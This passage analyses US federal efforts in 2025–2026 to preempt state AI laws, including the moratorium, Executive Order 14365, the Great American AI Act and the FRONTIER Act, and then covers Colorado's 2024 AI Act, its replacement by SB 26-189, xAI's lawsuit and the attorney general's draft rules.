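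The DSA applied on the date the EU had set, so Austria could plan its repeal to the day, whereas the EU has already postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. American states face no country-of-origin rule, so a state can generally apply its law to an out-of-state company that serves its residents, unless federal law preempts the state law or the state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce.

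## US federal attempts to override state AI laws

The United States has no general federal AI law, so states have been free to pass their own. Since 2025, federal politicians have tried several times to displace those state laws. The first proposals would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws without putting any federal rule in their place, and lawmakers only later began to offer federal duties in exchange. In Europe, by contrast, the EU had already adopted its AI Act when the European Commission objected to Italy's bill.

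Between May 2025 and October 2026, members of Congress, the White House and one AI company produced eight proposals or orders aimed at overriding state AI laws. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the bills. The broad versions failed, and the proposals that followed mostly covered fewer state laws and required more of AI companies.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the moratorium would have covered laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would have exempted laws that made AI easier to use and general laws that treated AI like everything else.

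The moratorium was very broad because it included "automated decision systems". The bill defined the term to cover software that produces a score, classification or recommendation that materially influences a human decision, so the moratorium would have applied to credit scoring and CV filters as well as chatbots. The bill would have placed no federal duties on companies in return.

Senate rules for budget bills exclude provisions that do not affect federal spending or revenue, so senators turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband money. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then agreed on a five-year version with more exceptions, but Blackburn abandoned the deal. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

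That vote, which opponents of preemption often cite, exaggerates the Senate's opposition. Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter there, also voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed and the outcome was clear. The vote did show that a moratorium without federal rules could not hold a majority, even in a Republican Senate.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic House member from Massachusetts who later co-wrote two preemption proposals, thinks the country came close to disaster. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that the moratorium would have erased California's and New York's laws on frontier models before they took effect, and that Illinois would not have its law requiring yearly independent safety audits. The moratorium would have blocked enforcement of such laws rather than erased them, and legislatures could still have passed them. But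 few legislators would spend a session on a law that nobody could enforce for ten years, so her prediction about Illinois is plausible.

### The defence bill and Executive Order 14365

Supporters tried again that autumn. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported on 19 November that Republican lawmakers were circulating language against the enforcement of state AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the defence bill, which attracts proposals that would struggle alone because Congress passes it every year. Trahan attributes this attempt to the White House. Congress left the language out of the bill.

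President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order could not preempt state laws by itself, so it instructed federal agencies to put pressure on the states in four ways:

- The Justice Department had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states. Its possible arguments included that a state law unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations already preempted it.
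- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list state laws that it considered onerous. The list had to include laws that required AI models to alter "truthful outputs", and laws that forced companies to disclose information in ways that violated the First Amendment.
- States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband programme, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants.
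- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would displace conflicting state rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its own ban on deceptive practices would override state laws on AI outputs.

These measures, including the new grant conditions, can bind the states only with a court's agreement or authority from Congress. The FTC's theory is particularly ambitious because it would use a general ban on deceiving consumers to strike down rules against discrimination. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, has contested every federal preemption move since the order. EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. This is slightly overstated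 for agencies, though Congress has given none of them a general power over AI.

The order can still influence state legislatures. A state that depends on federal grants may drop a bill because it fears a long dispute, even if it would probably win. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination (the use of AI in ways that disadvantage protected groups), claiming it might force models to produce false results. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, later sued Colorado over the same law.

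In July 2026, the administration was still citing Colorado's AI law in a new proposal against state AI laws, although Colorado had already repealed it, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The proposal could no longer displace anything in Colorado, so its practical target was other states that might pass similar laws.

### The framework of March 2026

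The executive order also told White House staff to write a recommendation for Congress, which the White House published in March 2026. It proposed that Congress preempt state laws that unduly burden AI. Under the proposal, states should not regulate AI development, burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it, or punish developers for what others do with their models.

States would keep their general laws on fraud and the protection of consumers and children. They would also keep control over their own use of AI and over planning decisions on data centres. The White House opposed a new federal regulator for AI and preferred to leave rules to each sector's existing agencies.

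The framework had more exceptions than the 2025 moratorium, but it was a set of principles rather than a bill, and the phrase "unduly burden" would have left courts to decide most cases. It also offered little in return for overriding state laws. Another executive order, issued in early June, only set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the White House was sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies.

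### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, two days after the voluntary reviews, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Four other House members, two from each party, joined them. The draft was the first proposal to combine preemption with substantial federal duties.

Section 121 would have barred states for three years from keeping or enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still have kept general laws, as well as rules on what happens after a model's release, including how companies distribute, sell and use it.

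In return, developers of frontier models would have had to publish reports on new models and report serious safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI. Large developers would also have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a federally licensed auditor within a year and every six months after that. Fines could have reached $1 million a day. CAISI's budget would have risen from $15 million to $100 million a year, according to a question-and-answer document from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

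Most of these duties came from state laws. Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft closely followed the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and likewise defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The sponsors described their plan as "federalizing" the three laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The sponsors also expected the draft to displace a California law that requires summaries of training data, and part of another on watermarks.

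The federal draft was less strict than the state laws it would replace in some ways and stricter in others. It gave developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, as California does, whereas New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Fines under the New York and Illinois laws can reach $3 million for later violations. The federal draft went further than California and New York on audits, and it would license auditors, which Illinois does not.

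The draft's weakest point was the boundary between development and use. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the centre-right American Action Forum, says it is unclear where the line would fall. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that this is because many state laws put duties on both developers and users, or require documents before release about a system that employers or hospitals will later use. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably have survived, but one that required companies to train or design a chatbot differently might not have.

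### The FRONTIER Act

The preemption clause caused the most controversy, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and the sponsors rewrote it within seven weeks. On 21 July 2026 they announced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill that covered only frontier models. Its text, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published, no longer preempts state laws on AI development in general. It defines three subjects on which states may not put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers:

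- disclosure of information about catastrophic risks, such as test results and safety plans
- audits and other outside checks of how a developer handles those risks
- reports to government about safety or security incidents

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as one involving an AI-assisted weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. States could still pass general laws, regulate companies and people that use AI, protect minors and control their own purchases of AI.

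The federal duties increase with a company's size. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it released a new model. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly compliance audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would need a licensed outside organisation to assess its risks continuously. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

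The FRONTIER Act's clause is much narrower than the one in the June draft, so states would keep more of their laws, but it has no end date. The June draft would have let states pass stricter rules again after three years, while the federal duties stayed in place as something close to a minimum. Under the FRONTIER Act, states would permanently lose the power to go beyond the federal rules on catastrophic risk, and only Congress could make those rules stricter.

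The word "new" is also ambiguous. A developer could argue that it covers any obligation that goes beyond federal law, while a state could argue that it protects laws already in force. The official *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office supports the developer's reading, because it describes the clause as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. The clause also has no delayed start date, although the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety plans and the licensing rules for assessors. States might have to stop enforcing their rules before the federal replacements were complete.

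Another part of the bill would displace state law without mentioning early AI laws. It would protect licensed assessors from lawsuits under state law when a catastrophic risk they assessed becomes real. Victims could sue only under a new federal rule, only for death or serious physical injury, and only if they could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A family could not sue an assessor in state court for negligently approving a dangerous model.

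The narrower clause won over some critics. Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced that Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, now supported the bill because states would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Others remained opposed. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still preempted state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. State whistleblower laws may survive, however, because employee protection is not among the three subjects the bill bars states from regulating.

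LegiScan's tracking page *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July and lists no further action. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

Senators were negotiating a bill of their own. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September 2026 Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design these models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill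 would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published a text, so outsiders could not tell which ones.

The negotiators were Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Cruz had led the campaign for the 2025 moratorium, and a year later he was discussing a federal power to stop a model's release. A duty of care would also go further than the FRONTIER Act in one respect, by giving courts a general standard for judging a developer's design choices.

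The third draft came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had circulated it confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would need no licence, and the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk to a court before blocking a model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act first and defend the order in court later. Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company admitted that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

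### Four questions and one example

The main proposals differ in which laws they displace, for how long and in exchange for what:

| Proposal | State laws affected | Duration | Federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Almost all AI-specific laws | Ten years, later five | None |
| Executive Order 14365 | Laws the administration considers onerous | No end date | None |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on development, and laws that unduly burden use | Not specified | No new regulator |
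| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically on model development | Three years | Safety plans, reports, audits every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports for frontier risks | Permanent | Safety plans, reports, audits, emergency orders |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Not yet public | Not yet public | Duty of care, power to block models |

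All of the bills whose terms are public set a ceiling on state AI laws rather than a floor. The order sets neither. The moratorium was an unusual ceiling because it would have blocked state laws without a federal rule in their place.

To illustrate the differences, suppose a state requires employers who screen applicants with software to pay for a yearly bias audit and to inform the applicants. The state also requires the software's vendor to test its scoring model for bias before selling it.

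Under the 2025 moratorium, the state could not have enforced either duty, because scoring software is an automated decision system. A rejected applicant could still have sued under the state's general law against employment discrimination, but would have had to discover the discrimination without the audit or the notice.

Executive Order 14365 leaves both the vendor's and the employer's duties in force. The state would risk a federal lawsuit and the loss of some broadband money, particularly if its rule pushed vendors to change their models' scores. The March framework would have overridden the vendor's duty, which regulates development. It would also have put the employer's duty at risk, because screening applicants is lawful without AI and an employer could argue that a yearly audit unduly burdened a lawful activity.

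The June draft would have left the rule's duty on employers in force, because that duty concerns the use of AI. The duty on vendors applies before release and specifically to AI, so it would probably have been unenforceable for three years. The state could have tried to save it by rewriting it as a condition of sale and arguing that offering a product comes after development.

Both duties would survive the FRONTIER Act, because neither concerns catastrophic risk. If the state also required vendors to tell its labour department when a bias safeguard failed, that duty might not survive. A vendor could cite the bill's clause on incident reports, which covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and lists the "material failure of a safety mitigation" as an example, without requiring a risk of catastrophic harm. The bill also counts anyone who builds or owns an AI model as a developer,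 whatever its size. A court would probably read the clause in line with its heading, which refers to frontier AI, but the state would have to win that argument.

The Senate draft's requirements would apply only to the most advanced models, so they would not cover ordinary hiring software. The text has not been published, so it is unclear whether the preemption clause would have the same limit.

None of the published proposals would have given applicants a federal audit or notice to replace the state's. The federal duties applied mostly to frontier models, while the earlier preemption clauses covered far more. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The FRONTIER Act comes closest to doing so because it displaces state law mainly on subjects where it adds federal duties.

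### How the states responded

State officials of both parties opposed the 2025 moratorium. Forty state attorneys general signed a letter against it, and 17 Republican governors asked Senate leaders to remove it. This made it hard to present the dispute as one between a Republican federal government and Democratic states.

State legislatures also kept passing AI laws. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, the year of the moratorium and the executive order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, a few days after Trump signed the order. In 2026 Illinois enacted its audit law, and Connecticut began requiring employers that announce mass layoffs to say whether the layoffs are related to AI. Trahan reports that California will soon certify independent evaluators and that New York's governor wants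 to build on the RAISE Act.

Other states were more cautious. Virginia's legislature considered licensing independent AI auditors but only ordered a study of the idea. Colorado replaced its broad law before it took effect. Federal pressure was one of several influences in such cases, along with company lobbying and doubts about whether the rules would work, so the number of new laws does not measure how many bills the executive order discouraged.

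In November 2026, according to Trahan, voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centres and chose limits in all but one case. These votes were more about electricity, land and noise than about how AI models behave, and the White House had never proposed to take local planning decisions from the states, so they are weak evidence of public support for state AI laws. They show, however, that local governments will keep regulating data centres whatever Congress does about AI models.

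### The dispute over preemption

Supporters of preemption mainly argue that AI rules should be uniform across the country. Executive Order 14365 warned of a patchwork of 50 regimes that would be hardest on start-ups, and accused states of regulating beyond their borders. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the FRONTIER Act for offering uniform standards instead of a patchwork. Most of the many state measures that supporters can cite have little to do with one another. Only a handful of laws address the safety practices of frontier model developers, and those laws share most of their definitions.

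Uniformity is a better argument for the FRONTIER Act than for the moratorium. Three states regulate the same few companies on the same subject, and those companies develop each model once for the whole country. A second audit by another state would probably raise costs more than it improved safety. The argument is weaker for hiring rules, because employers act locally and already deal with employment laws that vary from state to state.

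Trahan's office also argued that rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers "can be better implemented at the federal level". Federal officials have access to classified information about weapons, which matters for judging some catastrophic risks, and the June draft would have increased CAISI's budget more than sixfold. These advantages depend on Congress funding CAISI and on an administration willing to use its powers. A president who dislikes AI regulation could leave the federal rules unenforced, though the FRONTIER Act reduces that risk by letting state attorneys general who opt in bring cases.

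The administration also argues that guardrails would cause the United States to lose its lead in AI to China. Trahan considers this argument debunked, since California's frontier law has been in force since January 2026 and many of the leading AI companies are still based in the state. Her evidence is suggestive but limited, because companies rarely move within a year and the California law is fairly light. The law also applies to developers that do business in the state wherever they are headquartered, so moving to Texas would not help them much.

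Opponents of preemption point to Congress's slowness to regulate technology. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that for two decades state lawmakers had been "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled. He called the preemption in the June draft a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling. The history of the moratorium supports his point about delay. If it had passed in 2025, the states would have been under a ban for more than a year while Congress enacted no general AI rules.

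The federal bills are the best evidence that early laws are useful. Their definitions, thresholds and reporting duties came largely from California, New York and Illinois. Events also fit Roderick Hills's argument that state regulation makes Congress more honest. Supporters of preemption first offered nothing in exchange for it, then offered audits and emergency powers after a series of defeats. AI systems also became more capable and public concern grew over the same months, so the states were not the only cause of this change.

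Trahan's position has something in common with both camps. In December 2026 she defended the state frontier laws as a blueprint, although her bill would displace much of what they require. The two are consistent if early state laws are a way to prepare federal ones. They are harder to defend together if the states' later improvements also matter, because a permanent federal ceiling would prevent those improvements.

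### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026, so they will control the Congress that writes the next bill. According to Associated Press figures cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), they took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. The new Congress meets in January 2027.

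Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act within months, with mandatory testing and narrower preemption of state laws. He thought Democrats might reach 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. Overcoming a filibuster takes 60 votes, so they would need four Republican senators. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members. A veto is therefore the main obstacle, and Hashim's forecast depends on Trump signing the bill.

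AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, describes steep odds for any AI law while Trump is in office, because he has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. It also quotes Ed Mills, an analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, who thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect. Mills suggests that a crisis could build support, or that Democrats could add AI rules to bills that must pass every year. The annual defence bill, which Republicans wanted to use against state laws in 2025, could be one of these.

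House plans from November would let states keep stronger laws. These are the first proposals in this series that would make a federal rule a minimum standard. Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act to place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, require reports of near misses, and let the government order corrections or pause a model when a developer fails to control catastrophic risk.

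A federal floor would suit the states, but it would remove the main reason for companies and Republicans to support a federal law. If Democrats insist on a floor and Trump insists on a ceiling, Congress will probably not pass a federal law before 2029. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms, although a federal standard is now possible. States that legislate in early 2027 therefore cannot know whether Congress will override their laws.

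## Colorado's AI Act, repealed before it took effect

Colorado legislated under the same uncertainty in May 2024, when it passed Senate Bill 24-205, often called the Colorado AI Act. According to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), the act gave the state the most far-reaching AI regulations in the nation. The state postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. Congress never overrode the original act, no court struck it down, and the attorney general never enforced it.

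### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was mainly about discrimination. Most of its duties applied to high-risk systems, meaning AI that "when deployed, makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision". A decision was consequential if it significantly affected a Colorado resident's access to any of eight things, or their cost or terms: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The list overlaps with the high-risk uses in the EU AI Act.

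The law required both the company that developed such a system and the organisation that used it (the deployer) to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". It defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavoured people because of race, age, disability, sex or another protected characteristic. Because the definition included impact, a company could be responsible for a biased result it had not intended.

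The act would have required developers to give deployers documentation on a system's training data, its limits, how it was tested for bias and how to monitor it. Developers would also have had to publish a summary of their high-risk systems. If a developer found that a system had caused, or probably caused, algorithmic discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and all known deployers.

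The act placed more duties on deployers, who had to run a risk management programme in line with a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. At least once a year, they had to carry out an impact assessment covering the system's risk of discrimination and what they had done about it. They had to tell people about the system before it helped decide their case. After an adverse decision, they had to explain the main reasons, identify the data used and its source, and offer a chance to correct errors and appeal, with human review if technically feasible.

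Organisations with fewer than 50 full-time employees could have skipped the risk programme and the impact assessment if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data. Only the attorney general could have enforced the law. A company that followed the prescribed steps would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, so most companies would probably have treated the paperwork as their main duty.

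### The governor's reservations and two start dates

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the bill on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". In a letter to lawmakers, he asked industry and others to use the time before the law was due to take effect to "fine tune the provisions". Forman, Glasser and Shah report in *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* that he also urged the legislature to "significantly improve" the law. One of his objections was that it regulated discriminatory results regardless of intent.

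Polis also wanted Congress to displace the law he was signing. He called for "a needed cohesive federal approach" that would "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens on innovators". *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, from the free-market R Street Institute, calls this perhaps the most remarkable part of the letter. Polis later backed the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, including Colorado's, according to Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*.

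The governor's position was consistent if he saw the law mainly as a way to start a national debate. But companies also learned from it that the text was provisional. A lender deciding in 2024 whether to hire compliance staff could read in his letter that he hoped the rules would change.

The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Lawmakers first tried to amend its substance. One bill, Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, would have redefined algorithmic discrimination as the use of AI in a way that violated existing anti-discrimination law, but it did not pass. In a special session in August 2025, the legislature agreed only to delay the start to 30 June 2026. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by legislative staff, says several task forces worked on the problem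 before the legislature settled on a replacement.

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the second start date of 30 June. All but a few sections of the new act take effect only on 1 January 2027, and no clause moves the June date. Read literally, the act left the old duties on the statute book for the second half of 2026. This made no practical difference, because only the attorney general could enforce them and he had already agreed in court not to. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the 2024 law "never implemented".

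### xAI's lawsuit

The agreement in court came from *xAI v. Weiser*, a lawsuit filed in federal court in April 2026. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued the attorney general, Phil Weiser, arguing that the 2024 law violated the US Constitution in four ways.

xAI's first claim was that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by forcing developers to shape their models' answers around the state's views on discrimination and to publish statements they would not otherwise make. However, the law exempted chatbots that only gave information and recommendations and whose terms of use banned discriminatory or harmful content, unless somebody used them in a consequential decision. Grok would mostly have come under the high-risk duties when used in such decisions, for instance by an employer ranking job applicants.

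xAI also argued that the law regulated business outside Colorado and so placed an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce. This claim has been harder to win since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court declined to strike down a California law on pork merely because it affected farmers in other states. Colorado could also reply that its duty of care protected only Colorado residents. xAI had a practical point, though, since a company that offers one model nationwide cannot easily build a separate version for one state.

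Under the Due Process Clause, a law can be void if people have to guess what it forbids. xAI said that terms such as "reasonably foreseeable risks" of algorithmic discrimination made people guess what the act forbade. The attorney general could clarify such terms in rules but had not adopted any.

The equal protection claim concerned the law's definition of algorithmic discrimination, which made an exception for using AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that the state was banning some unequal treatment while approving other kinds. The state could answer that the exception covered only who was invited to apply, not who was chosen.

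The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side later that month. It argued mainly on equal protection grounds, saying the law pressured companies to treat people differently by race or sex to avoid unequal results. Executive Order 14365 had already criticised Colorado's law by name. No federal AI statute preempted the law, so the government relied on the Constitution.

On 27 April, the court suspended enforcement. The state and xAI had agreed on the halt, so the judge did not need to decide whether xAI was likely to win. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) calls the order a temporary restraining order, which might suggest that a judge had found xAI's arguments strong, but no court has ruled on the merits of any of the four claims. Colorado gave up little by agreeing, since lawmakers were already working on a replacement.

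*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the lawsuit was continuing and enforcement remained suspended. No ruling appears to have followed by early December. Courts usually dismiss challenges to repealed laws as moot, so xAI would probably have to amend its complaint to contest the new act. SB 26-189 dropped the duty of care, the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exception, which were the main targets of the vagueness and equal protection claims. xAI could renew its free speech claim against the new notices and explanations, but these require companies to state facts about their own decisions, and courts tend to accept such requirements more readily.

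The lawsuit probably affected the timing of the repeal more than the decision to rewrite the law. The legislature postponed the law in August 2025, four months before the executive order and eight months before xAI sued. Polis had been asking for changes since the day he signed it.

### The old and the new text

Senator Robert Rodriguez led both bills. The first had nine sponsors, and the second had 45, including several Republicans. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, Rodriguez argues that people who lose a home, a job or health care because of automated technology deserve to know the criteria and to have a chance to correct mistakes. This describes the new act well, but the old one was meant to do more. The table compares the 2024 text with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate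 Bill 26-189*.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | "High-risk" AI systems, which infer from inputs how to produce outputs | "Automated decision-making technology", which processes personal data and computes an output used in decisions about people |
| Link to the decision | "Substantial factor": helps make the decision and could change the outcome | "Materially influence": more than a minimal factor, and affects the outcome |
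| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care for developers and deployers | No new duty; existing anti-discrimination law applies |
| Impact assessments | At least once a year | None |
| Before a decision | Notice and a description of the system, normally sent to each person | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Main reasons, types of data and their sources | Within 30 days, the decision and the technology's role in it; more about the data on request |
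| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Small organisations | Largely exempt from risk programmes and assessments | No exemption by size |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to correct the violation |

The change from "high-risk" to "automated decision-making technology" widened the law in one respect. The 2024 definition required a system to infer how to generate its output, so the owner of a simple points formula could argue that it was not AI. The 2026 definition covers software that processes personal data and computes a score that guides a decision. The main exception for simple tools covers spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning.

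The second change narrowed the law. Under the original act, an AI output was a "substantial factor" if it helped with a decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". To "materially influence" a decision, the output must actually affect it, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending, and must be more than a minimal factor. The legislature took this definition almost word for word from the framework of the Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026). A company can now argue that its staff saw the score but decided on other grounds. Since the company keeps the records, the attorney general may find this hard to disprove.

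Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, a law firm's note, calls the new framework "decidedly narrower" because it omits the old act's risk programmes, impact assessments and duty of care. The new act also adds a section on liability. If a biased tool leads to a discrimination lawsuit under existing state law, the court must apportion fault between the developer and the deployer. Any contract clause that shields either of them from paying for its own discrimination is void, with an exception for developers whose customers misuse the product.

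The 2024 law also required companies to tell people when they were talking to an AI system, unless this was obvious. SB 26-189 dropped that rule, but a separate chatbot law, HB 26-1263, has a similar one and takes effect on the same day.

### One tenant-screening tool under both laws

Suppose a property company with 30 employees rents out flats in Denver. It buys software that scores each applicant from 0 to 100 using credit records, rental history and eviction filings. The software recommends accepting the applicant, asking for a larger deposit or declining, and a leasing agent makes the final decision. One applicant scores 38 because the software has linked somebody else's eviction to her name, and the agent turns her down.

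Under the 2024 law, the software would have counted as high-risk because it helps decide who gets housing. The vendor would have had to test it for bias, document the results for the property company and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The property company would have had to take the same care, but because of its size it could have skipped the annual impact assessment. It would have had to tell the applicant about the system beforehand and then give her the main reasons for the refusal, the source of the data, a way to correct the eviction record and an appeal.

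Under the 2026 act, the software is automated decision-making technology that materially influences a lease. The company can announce it with a prominent notice on its application page. Within 30 days of refusing the applicant, the company must describe the decision and the software's role. It must also tell her how to request the names of the software and its developer, and the types and sources of the data. She can ask how to correct the eviction record, but she cannot demand a correction to the score itself, because the act excludes scores, predictions and opinions.

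She can also ask for a human review. The reviewer must have the power to override the decision, must look at the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". A company with hundreds of applicants for a few flats might claim that meeting this standard every time is not commercially reasonable.

The two laws have much the same result for this applicant. They differ more if the software's data is correct but it gives lower scores to applicants from some ethnic groups because it relies on a statistical pattern, such as short credit histories. No individual refusal looks mistaken, so a correction or a review may not reveal the problem. The 2024 law would have required the vendor to look for such patterns and report any discrimination it found, while the 2026 act doesn't require either company to look. A rejected applicant can still sue under the state's anti-discrimination law,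 but would need evidence that only the vendor and its customers are likely to hold.

The two laws also treat an ignored score differently. If the agent rejected somebody because the flat was already taken, the score could still count as a substantial factor under the old test if it had helped with the decision, because it was capable of changing the outcome. Under the new test, it would not have materially influenced the refusal.

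A landlord who also operates in California must comply with that state's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan explains that California's rules apply only when the technology substantially replaces human decision-making. If the agent understands the score, weighs it against other information and can overrule it, California's rules would not cover the software, but Colorado's would. Unlike Colorado, California also exempts most small businesses. The two states' rules therefore still form the kind of patchwork that companies complained about.

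### The attorney general's rules

SB 26-189 leaves many details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on the explanations people receive and on their rights to correction and review. He may also adopt rules on the meaning of "materially influence". The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time.

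The Colorado Attorney General's office collected informal comments until 13 July 2026 and filed draft rules on 11 August, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. It promised a revised draft by 23 September but released it on 6 October. The public hearing took place on 26 October.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would restore part of what the legislature had removed. Unlike the 2024 law, the 2026 act does not expressly require companies to give the main reasons for an adverse decision. The draft rules would require this, and they would not allow vague reasons such as "internal standards". In one example, a landlord asks for a larger deposit because software has predicted property damage. The landlord would have to disclose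 the tenant's risk score, 82 out of 100, and the rental and credit history behind it.

The draft would also require companies to name every source of personal data on request, including the original source of data that came through a broker. This could be the most useful rule for the applicant with the wrong eviction record, because she would know whom to contact. Landlords who use credit reports must already send a notice under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act when they turn somebody down. The draft lets them add Colorado's information to that notice, which avoids some duplicate paperwork.

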